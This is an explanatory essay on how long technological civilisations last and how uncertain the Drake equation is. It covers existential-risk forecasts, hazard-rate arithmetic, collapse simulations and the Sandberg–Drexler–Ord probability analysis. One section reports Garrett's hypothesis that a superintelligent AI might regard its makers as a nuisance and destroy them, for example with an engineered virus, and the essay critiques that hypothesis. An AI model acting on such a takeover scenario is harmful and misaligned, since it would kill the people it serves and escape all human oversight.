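The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, collected such judgements and tested whether argument would bring them closer together. Some participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports 89 superforecasters, which leaves 80 experts.

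Participants made, shared, debated and revised their forecasts over four stages. Correct forecasts of extinction can't be rewarded after the event, so the organisers gave bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting what other participants would say. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humans within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

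| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI was 12 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 2 per cent.

Four months of discussion barely changed participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support of the second explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

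The experts' figures may be too high. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed out that 42 per cent of the experts, but only 9 per cent of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on these risks. About half the experts dropped out, and the most concerned may have been the most likely to stay. The participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave lower estimates of the risks, though someone can predict opinions well and still be wrong about extinction.

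The wording of the question may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of a percentage. An institute employee replied that the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but nobody had tested it.

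The newest comparable figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophe, defined as in the tournament. The published results do not cover extinction. The experts considered two possible futures, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI.

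| By the year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15 per cent. This figure and the 10 per cent for AI are slightly below the tournament experts' 2022 estimates, but the panels consisted of different people.

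### From a risk to a lifetime

If a civilisation has a chance p of ending within some number of years, and the risk is constant, then:

hazard rate = −ln(1 − p) / years

L = 1 / hazard rate

Dividing p by the number of years would slightly understate the hazard rate, because fewer civilisations remain to fail as time passes. The logarithm corrects for this. For Ord's estimate of one in six per century, −ln(5/6) is 0.182, which gives a hazard rate of 0.00182 a year and an L of about 550 years.

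The next table converts the other forecasts the same way, counting 78 years from the tournament to 2100 and 74 from the 2026 survey.

| Forecast | Event | Average wait for it, if the risk is constant (years) | Chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 550 | 16% |
| 2022 experts | Extinction | 1,300 | 45% |
| 2022 superforecasters | Extinction | 7,800 | 88% |
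| 2022 experts | Death of 10% of humans | 350 | 6% |
| 2022 superforecasters | Death of 10% of humans | 830 | 30% |
| 2026 experts, rapid AI progress | Death of 10% of humans | 460 | 11% |

Only the first three rows can serve as estimates of L. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people, who would presumably go on using radio, so the last three rows give the average time between catastrophes. The extinction forecasts err in the other direction, because they leave out collapses that end technology for good without killing everyone, and civilisations that simply stop emitting signals.

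These values of L also depend on the risk never falling. If Ord's risk lasts only ten centuries, the chance of surviving all ten is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 per cent. If the survivors then last a billion years, the two-group formula gives an L of about 160 million years, which is 300,000 times the value that the same forecast gives when the risk never falls.

At a birth rate of one civilisation per 100,000 years, the shorter lifetime gives an N of 0.0055 and the longer one an N of 1,600. At one birth per billion years, even the longer lifetime gives an N of 0.16.

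By comparison, the gap between the tournament's two groups hardly matters. If the dangerous period lasts 1,000 years, 45 per cent of civilisations survive it at the experts' rate and 88 per cent at the superforecasters', which changes L by a factor of two. L depends much more on what happens afterwards. If the survivors still faced natural dangers at the highest rate that fits the age of our species, about one in 87,000 a year, Ord's forecast would give an L of only about 14,500 years.

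None of these forecasts extends beyond 2120. Ord does not expect the risk to stay constant. According to *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, he regards the present level as historically abnormal and thinks deliberate policy can reduce it, so it would be wrong to attribute an L of 550 years to him.

The experts' median answers in the 2026 survey imply that, under rapid AI progress, the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI is about 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and 0.1 per cent a year from then until 2100. If the risk kept halving every 50 years, about 85 per cent of civilisations in our position would never suffer such a catastrophe. If it stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, nearly all of them would suffer one within 5,000 years. The medians come from separate questions, so the fall in risk may not represent any one expert's opinion.

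The conversion also treats every civilisation as equally at risk. If one civilisation in 100 faced a risk of one in 10,000 per century instead of the risk Ord estimates, L would rise from 550 years to about 10,500. An accurate forecast for humans would not show whether such civilisations exist.

Sotos instead calculates the hazard rate by multiplying E, the number of people or organisations able to end their civilisation, by P, the chance per year that a given one of them does so. L then cannot exceed 1/(E × P). For nuclear weapons he puts E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology he counted about 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years.

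With an E of 180,000, a P of one in 100 million would produce Ord's risk of one in six per century. If P were one in ten million, L would be at most about 55 years. Sotos concludes that a civilisation like ours has a median survival time of decades to centuries. Only one civilisation in a trillion trillion would survive for 80 times the median.

Sotos's value for E is probably far too high, because most people who can edit genes could not make and spread a pathogen that would end civilisation. He accepts that better defences would reduce E. His argument also holds only if E × P stays high in all but a tiny minority of civilisations.

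### Simulated collapses and recoveries

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* examines what happens after a collapse, which a forecast of collapse leaves open. Celia Blanco, Jacob Haqq-Misra and George Profitiliotis simulated ten possible futures for humanity over 1,000 years, using scenarios from an earlier study that had varied the form of government, the supply of resources and the kind of technology.

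Each simulated civilisation begins with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out, or earlier if an outside disaster strikes, with a fixed chance each year. It then lies dormant for some decades, recovers part of its original stock and starts again. Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times with slightly different inputs. The table shows seven of the ten scenarios.

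| Scenario | Description | Average number of collapses | Share of the time active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | Egalitarian, abundant resources | 0 | 100% |
| Out of Eden | Harmony with nature and machines | 0 | 100% |
| Transhumanism | Humans merge with technology | Fewer than one | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina | Aggressive technological expansion | 1.5 | 91% |
| Ouroboros | Repeated collapse and regrowth | 2 | 87% |
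| Restoration | Rebuilding after an earlier collapse | 7.5 | 57% |
| Living with the Land | Low-impact, short of resources | 6.6 | 38% |

The lowest figure is easy to check by hand. Living with the Land begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is dormant for 100 years, recovers a tenth of its original stock, uses that up in 24 years, and collapses again. It completes this cycle six times in the remaining 760 years, so it is active for 240 + 6 × 24 = 384 years out of 1,000.

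The results therefore follow closely from the inputs, which Blanco and colleagues chose by judgement. They say the values for collapse and recovery do not come from observation. The two scenarios that never collapse cannot collapse, because they use up no resources and face no outside disasters. The 200 runs vary most of the inputs by only about 5 per cent, so the spread of results does not reflect how uncertain the inputs are.

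Blanco and colleagues also changed the inputs one at a time in the seven scenarios that always collapse. In most of them, the rate at which a civilisation uses resources and the share it recovers after a collapse mattered more than outside disasters. For example, if Living with the Land recovered 35 per cent of its stock after each collapse instead of 10 per cent, it would be active for 58 per cent of the period. The exception was Sword of Damocles, a high-technology society with a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster every year.

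The model's assumptions partly determine this ranking. Six of the seven scenarios begin with too few resources to last 1,000 years, and three of those six have no outside disasters. The finding that recovery matters is more robust, because a civilisation that collapses repeatedly spends its time either rebuilding or using up what it has rebuilt.

Every collapse in the simulations ends in recovery, so they cannot provide a value for L. They can only suggest how far to reduce it for inactive periods, which in the worst scenario divides N by about 2.6. The reduction would be larger over longer periods, because once Living with the Land has used up its original stock, it is active for only 24 years in every 124, or 19 per cent of the time. That fivefold reduction is still tiny compared with the factor of 300,000 that depends on whether the risk ends.

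Some traces of technology would also persist through the inactive periods. Tetrafluoromethane, an industrial gas, stays in the air for about 50,000 years, so a planet whose factories had been idle for a century would still have nearly all of the gas they had emitted.

### Burnout or stability

Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed in 2022 that every planetary civilisation faces a choice between "asymptotic burnout" and "homeostatic awakening". In Blanco and colleagues' summary, a civilisation that burns out grows faster and faster until it collapses, while one that awakens deliberately limits its growth and settles into a long-term balance.

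The argument for burnout depends on superlinear growth, in which doubling a society's size more than doubles its rate of growth. When the rate rises as size to the power 1.15, for example, each doubling takes 90 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 25 years, infinitely many doublings would take about 250 years in total. No society can grow infinitely large, so before then it must change how it lives, find an innovation that starts a new cycle of growth, or collapse. Each new cycle is shorter, so the next innovation has to come sooner.

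Ordinary exponential growth also runs into limits, but more slowly. Wilman and colleagues report that if energy use kept growing by 2.6 per cent a year, waste heat would begin to warm the Earth directly by about 2250. In a stable alternative they describe, a steady population using 75 gigajoules per person a year, enough for a good quality of life, could meet its energy needs with the equivalent of solar panels on less than a tenth of the land.

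*On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) reports the claim that the second law of thermodynamics dooms any society powerful enough to alter its whole planet. The second law makes waste heat unavoidable, but a planet can radiate a steady amount of it into space indefinitely, so the problem is insoluble only if the society's waste heat keeps growing.

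If Wong and Bartlett are right, L depends on the fraction of civilisations that stabilise, which they give no way to measure. A stable civilisation that used little energy and did not expand might also be too faint to detect, and so add almost nothing to N.

### AI as the cause of short lifetimes

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the radio astronomer Michael Garrett proposes that AI destroys nearly all civilisations before they spread to other planets. He argues that AI advances much faster than space travel because it depends mainly on computation and data, while space travel has to overcome limits of energy and materials. A civilisation will therefore build superintelligent AI while it still lives on one planet. Even before then, military AI might escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Once superintelligence exists,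 it might see its makers as a nuisance and destroy them, for example with an engineered virus. A civilisation spread over several planets could survive such a disaster on one of them, but Garrett expects the disaster to come first.

He concludes that L is between 100 and 200 years. With a birth rate of 0.01 civilisations a year, which he describes as optimistic, this gives an N of 1 to 2. At the same birth rate, civilisations that lasted a million years would number 10,000, so AI would make an enormous difference.

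An L of 100 to 200 years implies a 39 to 63 per cent chance of destruction every century. This is far higher than Ord's 10 per cent for AI, and higher than either tournament group's estimate of the chance of any catastrophe by 2100.

The disaster would also have to be almost universal. If one civilisation in five million escaped it and lasted a billion years, that alone would add 200 years to L and at least double it. Garrett's claim that all civilisations would fail in the same way is based on the speed of technological change on Earth.

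The most common reply to Garrett is that a superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist. Wilman and colleagues consider the consequences for the search for other civilisations "less clear-cut" than he suggests, because machines might be detectable and would be better suited than living things to long journeys between stars. Whether the machines would also threaten themselves is more speculative. Because L measures how long technology stays detectable, whoever runs it, AI could lengthen L while ending the species that built it. Garrett's conclusion holds only if the machines disappear too, which they would in his nuclear war but not obviously in his other scenario.

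According to Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the destruction of civilisations could explain why nobody sees their probes only if it happens before AI systems can maintain and extend an industry in space with little help. After that, sending out probes would take little energy, and a disaster on one planet would no longer end the civilisation. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, as much as a large power station produces in half a day, and could cross the Galaxy in about ten million years. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) similarly notes that anything that destroys civilisations after they have launched self-copying probes cannot explain why nobody sees the probes.

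Ivliev's argument assumes that machines would choose to spread. He is replying partly to the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that civilisations guided by rational AI might see no point in large-scale expansion. Ivliev answers that spreading a few quiet probes would still be a sensible precaution against disaster. Neither has evidence about what goals such machines would have.

Garrett's own recommendations also count against an L as low as 200 years. He calls for international regulation of AI and for settlements on other planets because he thinks they could save humanity. If they could, they would presumably have saved some other civilisations too.

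## Combining the factors as probability distributions

L, the average time a civilisation stays detectable, could be a century or hundreds of millions of years, and f_i, the fraction of living planets where intelligence evolves, could be anything from one in a trillion to 1. People who estimate N usually replace each range with a single best guess and multiply the guesses. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this makes the existence of other civilisations seem far more certain than the evidence allows. They think the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between expecting a Galaxy full of civilisations and detecting none, comes mostly from treating guesses as known values.

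### What goes wrong with best guesses

They illustrate the problem with an imaginary equation in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star. The factors are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The Galaxy has 100 billion stars.

The best guess for each of the nine factors is 0.1, so their product is one in a billion and the expected number of civilisations is 100. The chance of an empty Galaxy is then e^(−100), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly drew all nine factors at random by computer, the Galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of the draws.

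The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations. In the second, the median is only about 9, and a minority of draws with thousands of civilisations raises the average. A factor can be at most double its best guess but can be a tenth or a hundredth of it, and a few low values together are enough to leave the Galaxy with no civilisations.

### Reshuffling the published estimates

Sandberg and colleagues applied this idea to the real equation in two ways. First, they collected dozens of published estimates of N, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million. Of these, 64 per cent are above 100, and anyone who accepted one of those higher estimates would consider an empty Galaxy almost impossible.

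They then picked one published estimate at random for each factor, multiplied the picks, and repeated this many times. Authors who are optimistic about life arising are often optimistic about intelligence too, and picking each factor separately removes that correlation. The median N was 100 and the mean 53 million. In 30 per cent of cases N was below 1, and in 10 per cent it was below one in ten billion, which would probably leave humans alone in the observable universe.

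They treat the chance that N is below 1 as the chance that humans are alone in the Galaxy. Averaging e^(−N) over all values of N is more exact, but it changed the answer by only about one percentage point.

Both percentages depend on which estimates are in the collection. When Sandberg and colleagues repeated the calculation on random resamples of it, the figure for the Galaxy ranged from 27 to 52 per cent and the one for the observable universe from 0.2 to 20 per cent. The method also measures how much authors disagree, which can be little even when a factor is uncertain because nobody has measured it.

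### Ranges based on the science

For their second method, Sandberg and colleagues chose a distribution for each factor themselves:

| Factor | Distribution |
|---|---|
| R∗ (stars per year) | Log-uniform from 1 to 100 |
| f_p | Log-uniform from 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Log-uniform from 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Calculated from a rate of abiogenesis with a median of one origin per planet and a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten |
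| f_i | Log-uniform from 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Log-uniform from 0.01 to 1 |
| L (years) | Log-uniform from 100 to 10 billion |

The strangest entry is the one for f_l, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. Like Spiegel and Turner, Sandberg and colleagues assume that life begins at a constant rate, but they express it per unit of volume. If λ is the rate, V the volume of suitable material on a planet and t the time for which conditions are right, then:

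f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt)

They put the uncertainty in t at about three powers of ten, because conditions may have been right for as little as ten million years or as long as ten billion. V is uncertain by at least 20 powers of ten, because life may have been able to start only in a thin film of concentrated chemicals on warm rock, rather than throughout an ocean.

Most of the uncertainty is in λ. If life began when one long molecule came together by chance, the odds against it grow exponentially with the molecule's length. Suppose the first self-copying molecule had to be one particular chain made from four kinds of building block. A random chain of 40 blocks would be the right one about once in 10²⁴ attempts, and a random chain of 160 blocks about once in 10⁹⁶. Someone who does not know whether 40 or 160 blocks were needed is therefore uncertain about λ by 72 powers of ten.

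Sandberg and colleagues compare the origin of life to protein folding. A protein must fold into the right shape to work, and one of moderate size would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to find that shape by trying shapes at random. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones that do. Some unknown chemical process may have similarly sped up the origin of life, but nobody has shown that one exists.

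They conclude that λVt is uncertain by at least 200 powers of ten, which is two standard deviations of 50 powers of ten on either side of the median. They set the median high, at one origin per planet, to bias the estimate against their conclusion.

This distribution gives only about a 2 per cent chance that f_l is between 1 and 99 per cent, so life very probably starts on almost all suitable planets or almost none. The other six factors give a median N of about 3,000 if f_l is 1, but N is close to zero if f_l is tiny.

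Combining the two possibilities gives a median N of 0.32 and a mean of 27 million. There is a 52 per cent chance that N is below 1, leaving humans alone in the Galaxy, and a 38 per cent chance that humans are alone in the observable universe. Multiplying the averages of the seven factors also gives about 27 million, so relying on a single figure can be badly misleading. Sandberg told Nola Taylor Tillman, in *Alien Life May Be Rare in Our Galaxy Today*, that the distribution could make "both the optimists and pessimists happy at the same time".

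The other factors make little difference. Even when Sandberg and colleagues set all of them to the most optimistic published values, the chance of being alone was 41 per cent for the Galaxy and 32 per cent for the observable universe. Raising the median rate of abiogenesis by a factor of ten billion lowers the 52 per cent only to about 45.

### Does survival dominate?

These distributions allow a direct test of the claim that L dominates the estimate of N. Sandberg and colleagues did not publish the figures in this test, which are calculated from the table of ranges.

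Taking logarithms turns the product of the seven factors into a sum. If the factors are independent, each contributes its own variance to the total variance of log N. A log-uniform factor that covers w powers of ten has a variance of w²/12. L covers eight, so its variance is 64/12, or 5.3. For f_l, the variance is about 0.34 times the square of the rate's standard deviation, which gives 852.

| Factor | Variance of its logarithm | Share of the total | Share if f_l is known to be 1 |
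|---|---|---|---|
| R∗ | 0.33 | 0.04% | 5% |
| f_p | 0.08 | 0.01% | 1% |
| n_e | 0.08 | 0.01% | 1% |
| f_l | 852 | 99.2% | – |
| f_i | 0.75 | 0.09% | 11% |
| f_c | 0.33 | 0.04% | 5% |
| L | 5.3 | 0.6% | 77% |

Survival is therefore the main source of uncertainty if life begins on every habitable planet, but it adds very little if the origin of life is as uncertain as Sandberg and colleagues think. L and f_l contribute equally when the standard deviation of the abiogenesis rate is about four powers of ten. For anyone whose plausible range for that rate (two standard deviations either side) covers more than about 16 powers of ten, the origin of life is the larger source of uncertainty.

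The variance exaggerates the importance of f_l because most of it comes from the difference between values such as 10⁻⁶⁰ and 10⁻¹²⁰, and the Galaxy is equally empty at both. A more useful measure is how the chance that N is below 1 changes with L. The last column of the next table keeps f_l at 1, sets f_c to 1, and gives f_i the range suggested by the timing of evolution on Earth, from one in a trillion to 1.

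| L (years) | f_l = 1 | Sandberg and colleagues' f_l | f_l = 1, f_i from one in a trillion to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 55% | 67% |
| 1 million | Under 1% | 47% | 50% |
| 10 billion | 0% | 44% | 17% |

If f_l is 1, whether we are alone in the Galaxy depends almost entirely on how long civilisations survive, and an average lifetime of a million years makes it almost certain that there are others. With Sandberg and colleagues' distribution for f_l, long survival can't bring the chance that we are alone much below a half, because about half of that distribution covers values so low that life hardly ever begins.

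In the last column, L accounts for only 30 per cent of the variance, but each tenfold increase in L lowers the chance of being alone by about eight percentage points throughout the range. How long civilisations survive can therefore matter a great deal even when it is not the largest source of uncertainty.

Another way to compare the factors is to see how much learning the value of one would change the estimate. Someone who starts with Sandberg and colleagues' 52 per cent and learns that f_l is 1 should lower it to 10 per cent. In this model, learning that civilisations last ten billion years lowers the 52 per cent only to 44 per cent. Learning that they last a century has a much larger effect, raising it to 82 per cent.

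### How uncertain is the origin of life?

Nearly all of this depends on the figure of 50 powers of ten, which is a judgement. The figure is reasonable if life had to wait for a long molecule to assemble by chance, but chemists do not know whether it did.

Widening the distribution for f_l around the same median also has a lopsided effect, adding only very small values because f_l cannot exceed 1. Suppose chemists proposed a new route to life without knowing how fast it worked. Another possible route can only make life more likely, but widening the distribution in response would make the Galaxy look emptier. The median would have to rise as well, and there is no agreed way to decide by how much.

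Baak and Snoek repeated the calculation and got 48 per cent for the Galaxy and 26 per cent for the observable universe, instead of the original 52 and 38. They attribute the gap to an unusually flat tail in the original distribution. A standard deviation of 50 in natural logarithms, about 22 powers of ten, reproduces their figures. The table shows how the results depend on this choice. Its last two rows are calculated from the same ranges.

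| Standard deviation of the abiogenesis rate (powers of ten) | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | L's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (Sandberg and colleagues) | 52% | 38% | 0.6% |
| 22 (Baak and Snoek) | 48% | 26% | 3% |
| 4 | 27% | 0.2% | 43% |
| None (f_l = 1) | 10% | 0% | 77% |

The result for the Galaxy is fairly robust. Cutting the standard deviation from 50 to 4 powers of ten only halves the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy, but it practically eliminates the chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

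Brian Lacki's *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) replaces the log-uniform distribution with a prior that gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in the number of zeros. A probability between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is then as likely as one between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻¹⁰. Lacki found an 18 per cent chance that aliens exist within the observable universe. The figure ranged from 1.4 to 47 per cent, depending on the lowest probability he allowed and the number of times intelligence could arise on one planet.

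*On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* goes to the opposite extreme and puts each step from planets to technology between 0.1 and 1. It argues that planets are the natural place for life to arise, and that civilisations can presumably come only from complex life. But even if all life begins on planets, it may begin on very few of them.

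Spahn and Teufl (2026) use a more careful model with moderate ranges in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*. They simulated planets that move between four stages (no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age") and can fall back to earlier ones. They then drew 100,000 random combinations of inputs and calculated the chance that Earth would by now have received a signal from within 500 light-years. In the combinations where this chance was 5 per cent or less, life or intelligence tended to take more than a billion years to appear, extinctions tended to be common, or technology tended to be short-lived. These combinations did not fall into separate groups, and no single factor dominated.

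That balance follows from the inputs. Spahn and Teufl let the average wait for life vary from a million to ten billion years, so even with the longest wait, life would have begun on about 40 per cent of planets five billion years old. They let the Space Age last between 10 and 10,000 years on average. Neither range is wide enough to outweigh the other, and neither includes the extreme cases that drive Sandberg and colleagues' results, in which life almost never begins or civilisations last for billions of years.

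Sandberg and colleagues also left out the early start of life on Earth because of the selection effect. If Kipping's odds of 13 to 1 in favour of fast abiogenesis are right, and conditions like those on the early Earth are common, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy falls from 52 to about 16 per cent, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe falls from 38 to about 5 per cent. This calculation works because Sandberg and colleagues' distribution puts nearly all its weight on very fast or very slow rates of abiogenesis, and the odds against every slow rate are about the same.

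### Factors that vary together

Both methods used by Sandberg and colleagues treat the factors as independent. If high values of one factor tend to go with high values of another, N has a wider spread. If f_l is 1 and the other six factors in the table of ranges all rise and fall together, the chance that N is below 1 is 29 per cent instead of 10. This is an extreme case, since nothing obvious links the rate of star formation to the survival of civilisations.

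Some links are plausible, since microbes could travel between stars and bursts of radiation could sterilise whole regions of the Galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues examined both possibilities and found they made only a modest difference. Factors can also be negatively correlated. If the technology that makes a civilisation detectable also tends to destroy it, as Morrison feared, f_c will be high where L is low, and N will vary less.

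Correlation between the factors matters most in interpreting a discovery of life elsewhere. Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that such a discovery would be bad news. If life is common and no advanced civilisations are visible, something must stop living planets from producing them, and that obstacle may lie in humanity's future.

Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested this argument with three unknowns:

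- r, the chance that a suitable planet develops primitive life;
- s, the chance that primitive life leads to a civilisation like ours;
- q, the chance that such a civilisation becomes advanced enough for astronomers to notice it anywhere in the observable universe.

They assumed that none of a very large number of planets had produced such an advanced civilisation, so r × s × q must be tiny. They then used three priors to calculate how finding primitive life on one other planet would change the expected value of q.

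The first prior gave equal weight to every value of r, s and q between 0 and 1. Verendel and Häggström thought this unreasonable, because it makes the chance that r is below 10⁻⁵⁰ only 10⁻⁵⁰. The second prior was log-uniform down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Under both priors, finding life lowered the expected value of q, as Hanson and Bostrom had argued, because the discovery makes a tiny r less likely and a small s or q more likely.

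The third prior was also log-uniform, but it set r, s and q equal, as they might be if some universes generally produce complexity more easily than others. With this prior, finding life raised the expected value of q, because it was evidence that every step is easier than previously thought. The result held with a small amount of the first prior mixed in, so it doesn't require the three chances to be exactly equal.

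Verendel and Häggström consider the third prior too extreme but still find the argument for bad news appealing. That argument is only as strong as the case for treating the steps as independent, and nobody has evidence on whether they are.

### Counting humanity as a data point

Baak and Snoek object that Sandberg and colleagues ignore the one civilisation known to exist. They accept Whitmire's argument that life on Earth is evidence about how easily life begins and extend it to the whole Drake equation.

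If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is n, the chance that there is at least one is 1 − e^(−n). This is 5 per cent when n is 0.051, so they reject lower values with 95 per cent confidence. The observable universe has about 67 billion times as many stars as the Galaxy, so the equivalent limit for N in the Galaxy is 8 × 10⁻¹³. Baak and Snoek then delete the part of the distribution below that limit:

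| Chance that humans are alone | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In the Galaxy | 48% | 32% |
| In the observable universe | 26% | 2.4% |

The second row changes so much because they count humans as alone whenever n is below 1, and their limit removes every value below 0.051. The 2.4 per cent is the remaining probability that n lies between 0.051 and 1. The figure for the Galaxy changes less because the limit still allows an N of one in a million.

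A sharp cut-off is unnecessarily crude. Bayes' theorem would weight each value of n by 1 − e^(−n), which reduces the chance of being alone in the observable universe to under 1 per cent on the same distribution. The limit would also make survival more important, because removing the lowest values of f_l raises L's share of the variance from 3 per cent to roughly a fifth.

The argument does not depend entirely on Whitmire. Brewer and colleagues, who correct for the selection effect, also conclude that the chance of there being any observers at all is what matters. Deciding how many planets to count is harder. Baak and Snoek count those in the observable universe and call this the most general limit. But Kipping and Lewis point out that the universe appears to be much larger than the part we can see. Most regions the size of the observable universe could then be empty, and observers would necessarily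 be in one that is not.

If the whole universe is a billion times larger than the observable part, the same 5 per cent rule allows n to be a billion times lower. The chance of being alone in the observable universe is then about 15 per cent instead of 2.4 per cent. If the universe is infinite, the rule sets no lower limit on n. The existence of humans therefore cannot rule out that they are alone in the observable universe without an assumption about how much lies beyond it.

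Baak and Snoek also calculated the chance that the observable universe contains at least one other civilisation, given that it contains one. The chance is 2.5 per cent if n is 0.051, 42 per cent if n is 1 and 93 per cent if n is 4. They suggest n = 1 as a conservative baseline because we know of exactly one civilisation, but this reasoning holds only if humans count as an ordinary observation.

### Does a middling answer need fine-tuning?

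Kipping and Lewis reach a pessimistic conclusion without assigning a range to each factor. They model the Galaxy as a fixed number of seats, which could be planets or stars, and assume that civilisations appear in empty seats at one rate and vanish from occupied ones at another. The population is steady when the number of seats that fill each year equals the number that empty.

Let x be the birth rate per empty seat divided by the death rate per occupied seat. This is the same as the average lifetime of a civilisation divided by the average time an empty seat waits for one. The fraction of seats that are occupied is then:

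F = x / (1 + x)

The share of seats occupied is 99 per cent if x is 100, half if x is 1 and 1 per cent if x is 0.01. On a graph where each step along the horizontal axis multiplies x by ten, F forms an S-shaped curve that stays close to 0, climbs over a few steps and then stays close to 1.

Kipping and Lewis think F can't be close to 1, because nobody has found signs of other civilisations and Earth had no civilisation for almost all of its history. Modern searches cover between 1,000 and 10,000 stars, so for one to succeed, F must be well above one in 10,000. An optimist therefore needs x to be between about one in 10,000 and 1. Since x could be almost any size, they regard needing this range as fine-tuning. If x is 10⁻³⁰, searching all 100 billion stars in the Galaxy instead of 10,000 makes success ten million times more likely, but the chance is still only 10⁻¹⁹.

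They also show that if x is log-uniform, the probability density of F is proportional to 1/(F(1 − F)), which is the Haldane prior. It is high near 0 and 1 and low in between, like the expected results of Jaynes's beaker experiment. Sandberg and colleagues' distribution for f_l has much the same shape, although they derived it from the chemistry of abiogenesis.

The fine-tuning argument is stronger against successful searches than against the existence of other civilisations. With 100 billion stars, an x between one in 100 billion and one in 10,000 puts N between 1 and ten million. This range spans seven powers of ten, compared with four for the optimist's range. Within it, the Galaxy has other civilisations, but a search of 10,000 stars would probably miss them. Sandberg and colleagues' ranges imply about a 43 per cent chance that N is in this middle region, a 5 per cent chance that it is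 above it, and a 52 per cent chance that it is below 1.

In this model, civilisations could survive for a very long time and still be rare. Raising their average lifetime from a century to ten billion years multiplies x by 100 million, which is not enough if x started at 10⁻³⁰. Kipping and Lewis say that a firm lower limit on x would strengthen the case for optimism, but they doubt that anything short of detecting another civilisation could provide one. They see two other grounds for optimism. Civilisations might still be spreading through the Galaxy, so that the population is not yet steady, though humans would then have to exist during a fairly brief transition. Alternatively, F might be close to 1 in most of the universe, with humans in a region that Hanson's grabby civilisations have not yet reached.

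Kipping and Lewis do not extend their pessimism to life in general, because current observations are consistent with life on nearly every Earth-like planet.

### What scientists think

Surveys of scientists give a more optimistic impression. Between February and June 2024, Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues asked researchers whether they agreed with statements that extraterrestrial life is likely to exist somewhere in the universe (*Surveys of the Scientific Community on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Life*, 2025). Between 37 and 45 per cent of the astrobiologists they contacted replied to each survey.

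| Statement | Astrobiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| Life of at least a basic kind is likely to exist | 86.6% |
| Organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria are likely to exist | 67.4% |
| Organisms with mental abilities at least equal to ours are likely to exist | 58.2% |

Fewer than 2 per cent disagreed with the first statement and 10.2 per cent with the third. The rest were neutral, either because they were less confident or because they did not want to speculate. Agreement fell by 19 percentage points between basic and complex life, but by only nine between complex and intelligent life. This suggests many astrobiologists think the step from basic to complex life is harder than the step from complex to intelligent life.

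Optimists might be more likely to become astrobiologists, so Vickers and colleagues also asked scientists in other fields whether they agreed with the first statement. Of the 534 who replied, 88.4 per cent agreed, slightly more than among astrobiologists, although strong disagreement was also more common. Physicists and biologists gave similar answers.

Vickers and colleagues think the result justifies at least moderate confidence that basic life exists elsewhere, but not high confidence, because the evidence behind the opinions is weak. They asked four people at the UK Centre for Astrobiology to score the evidence for the first statement, and the panel settled on 7 out of 10 after about 20 minutes. An anonymous reviewer of the study thought the evidence was effectively zero.

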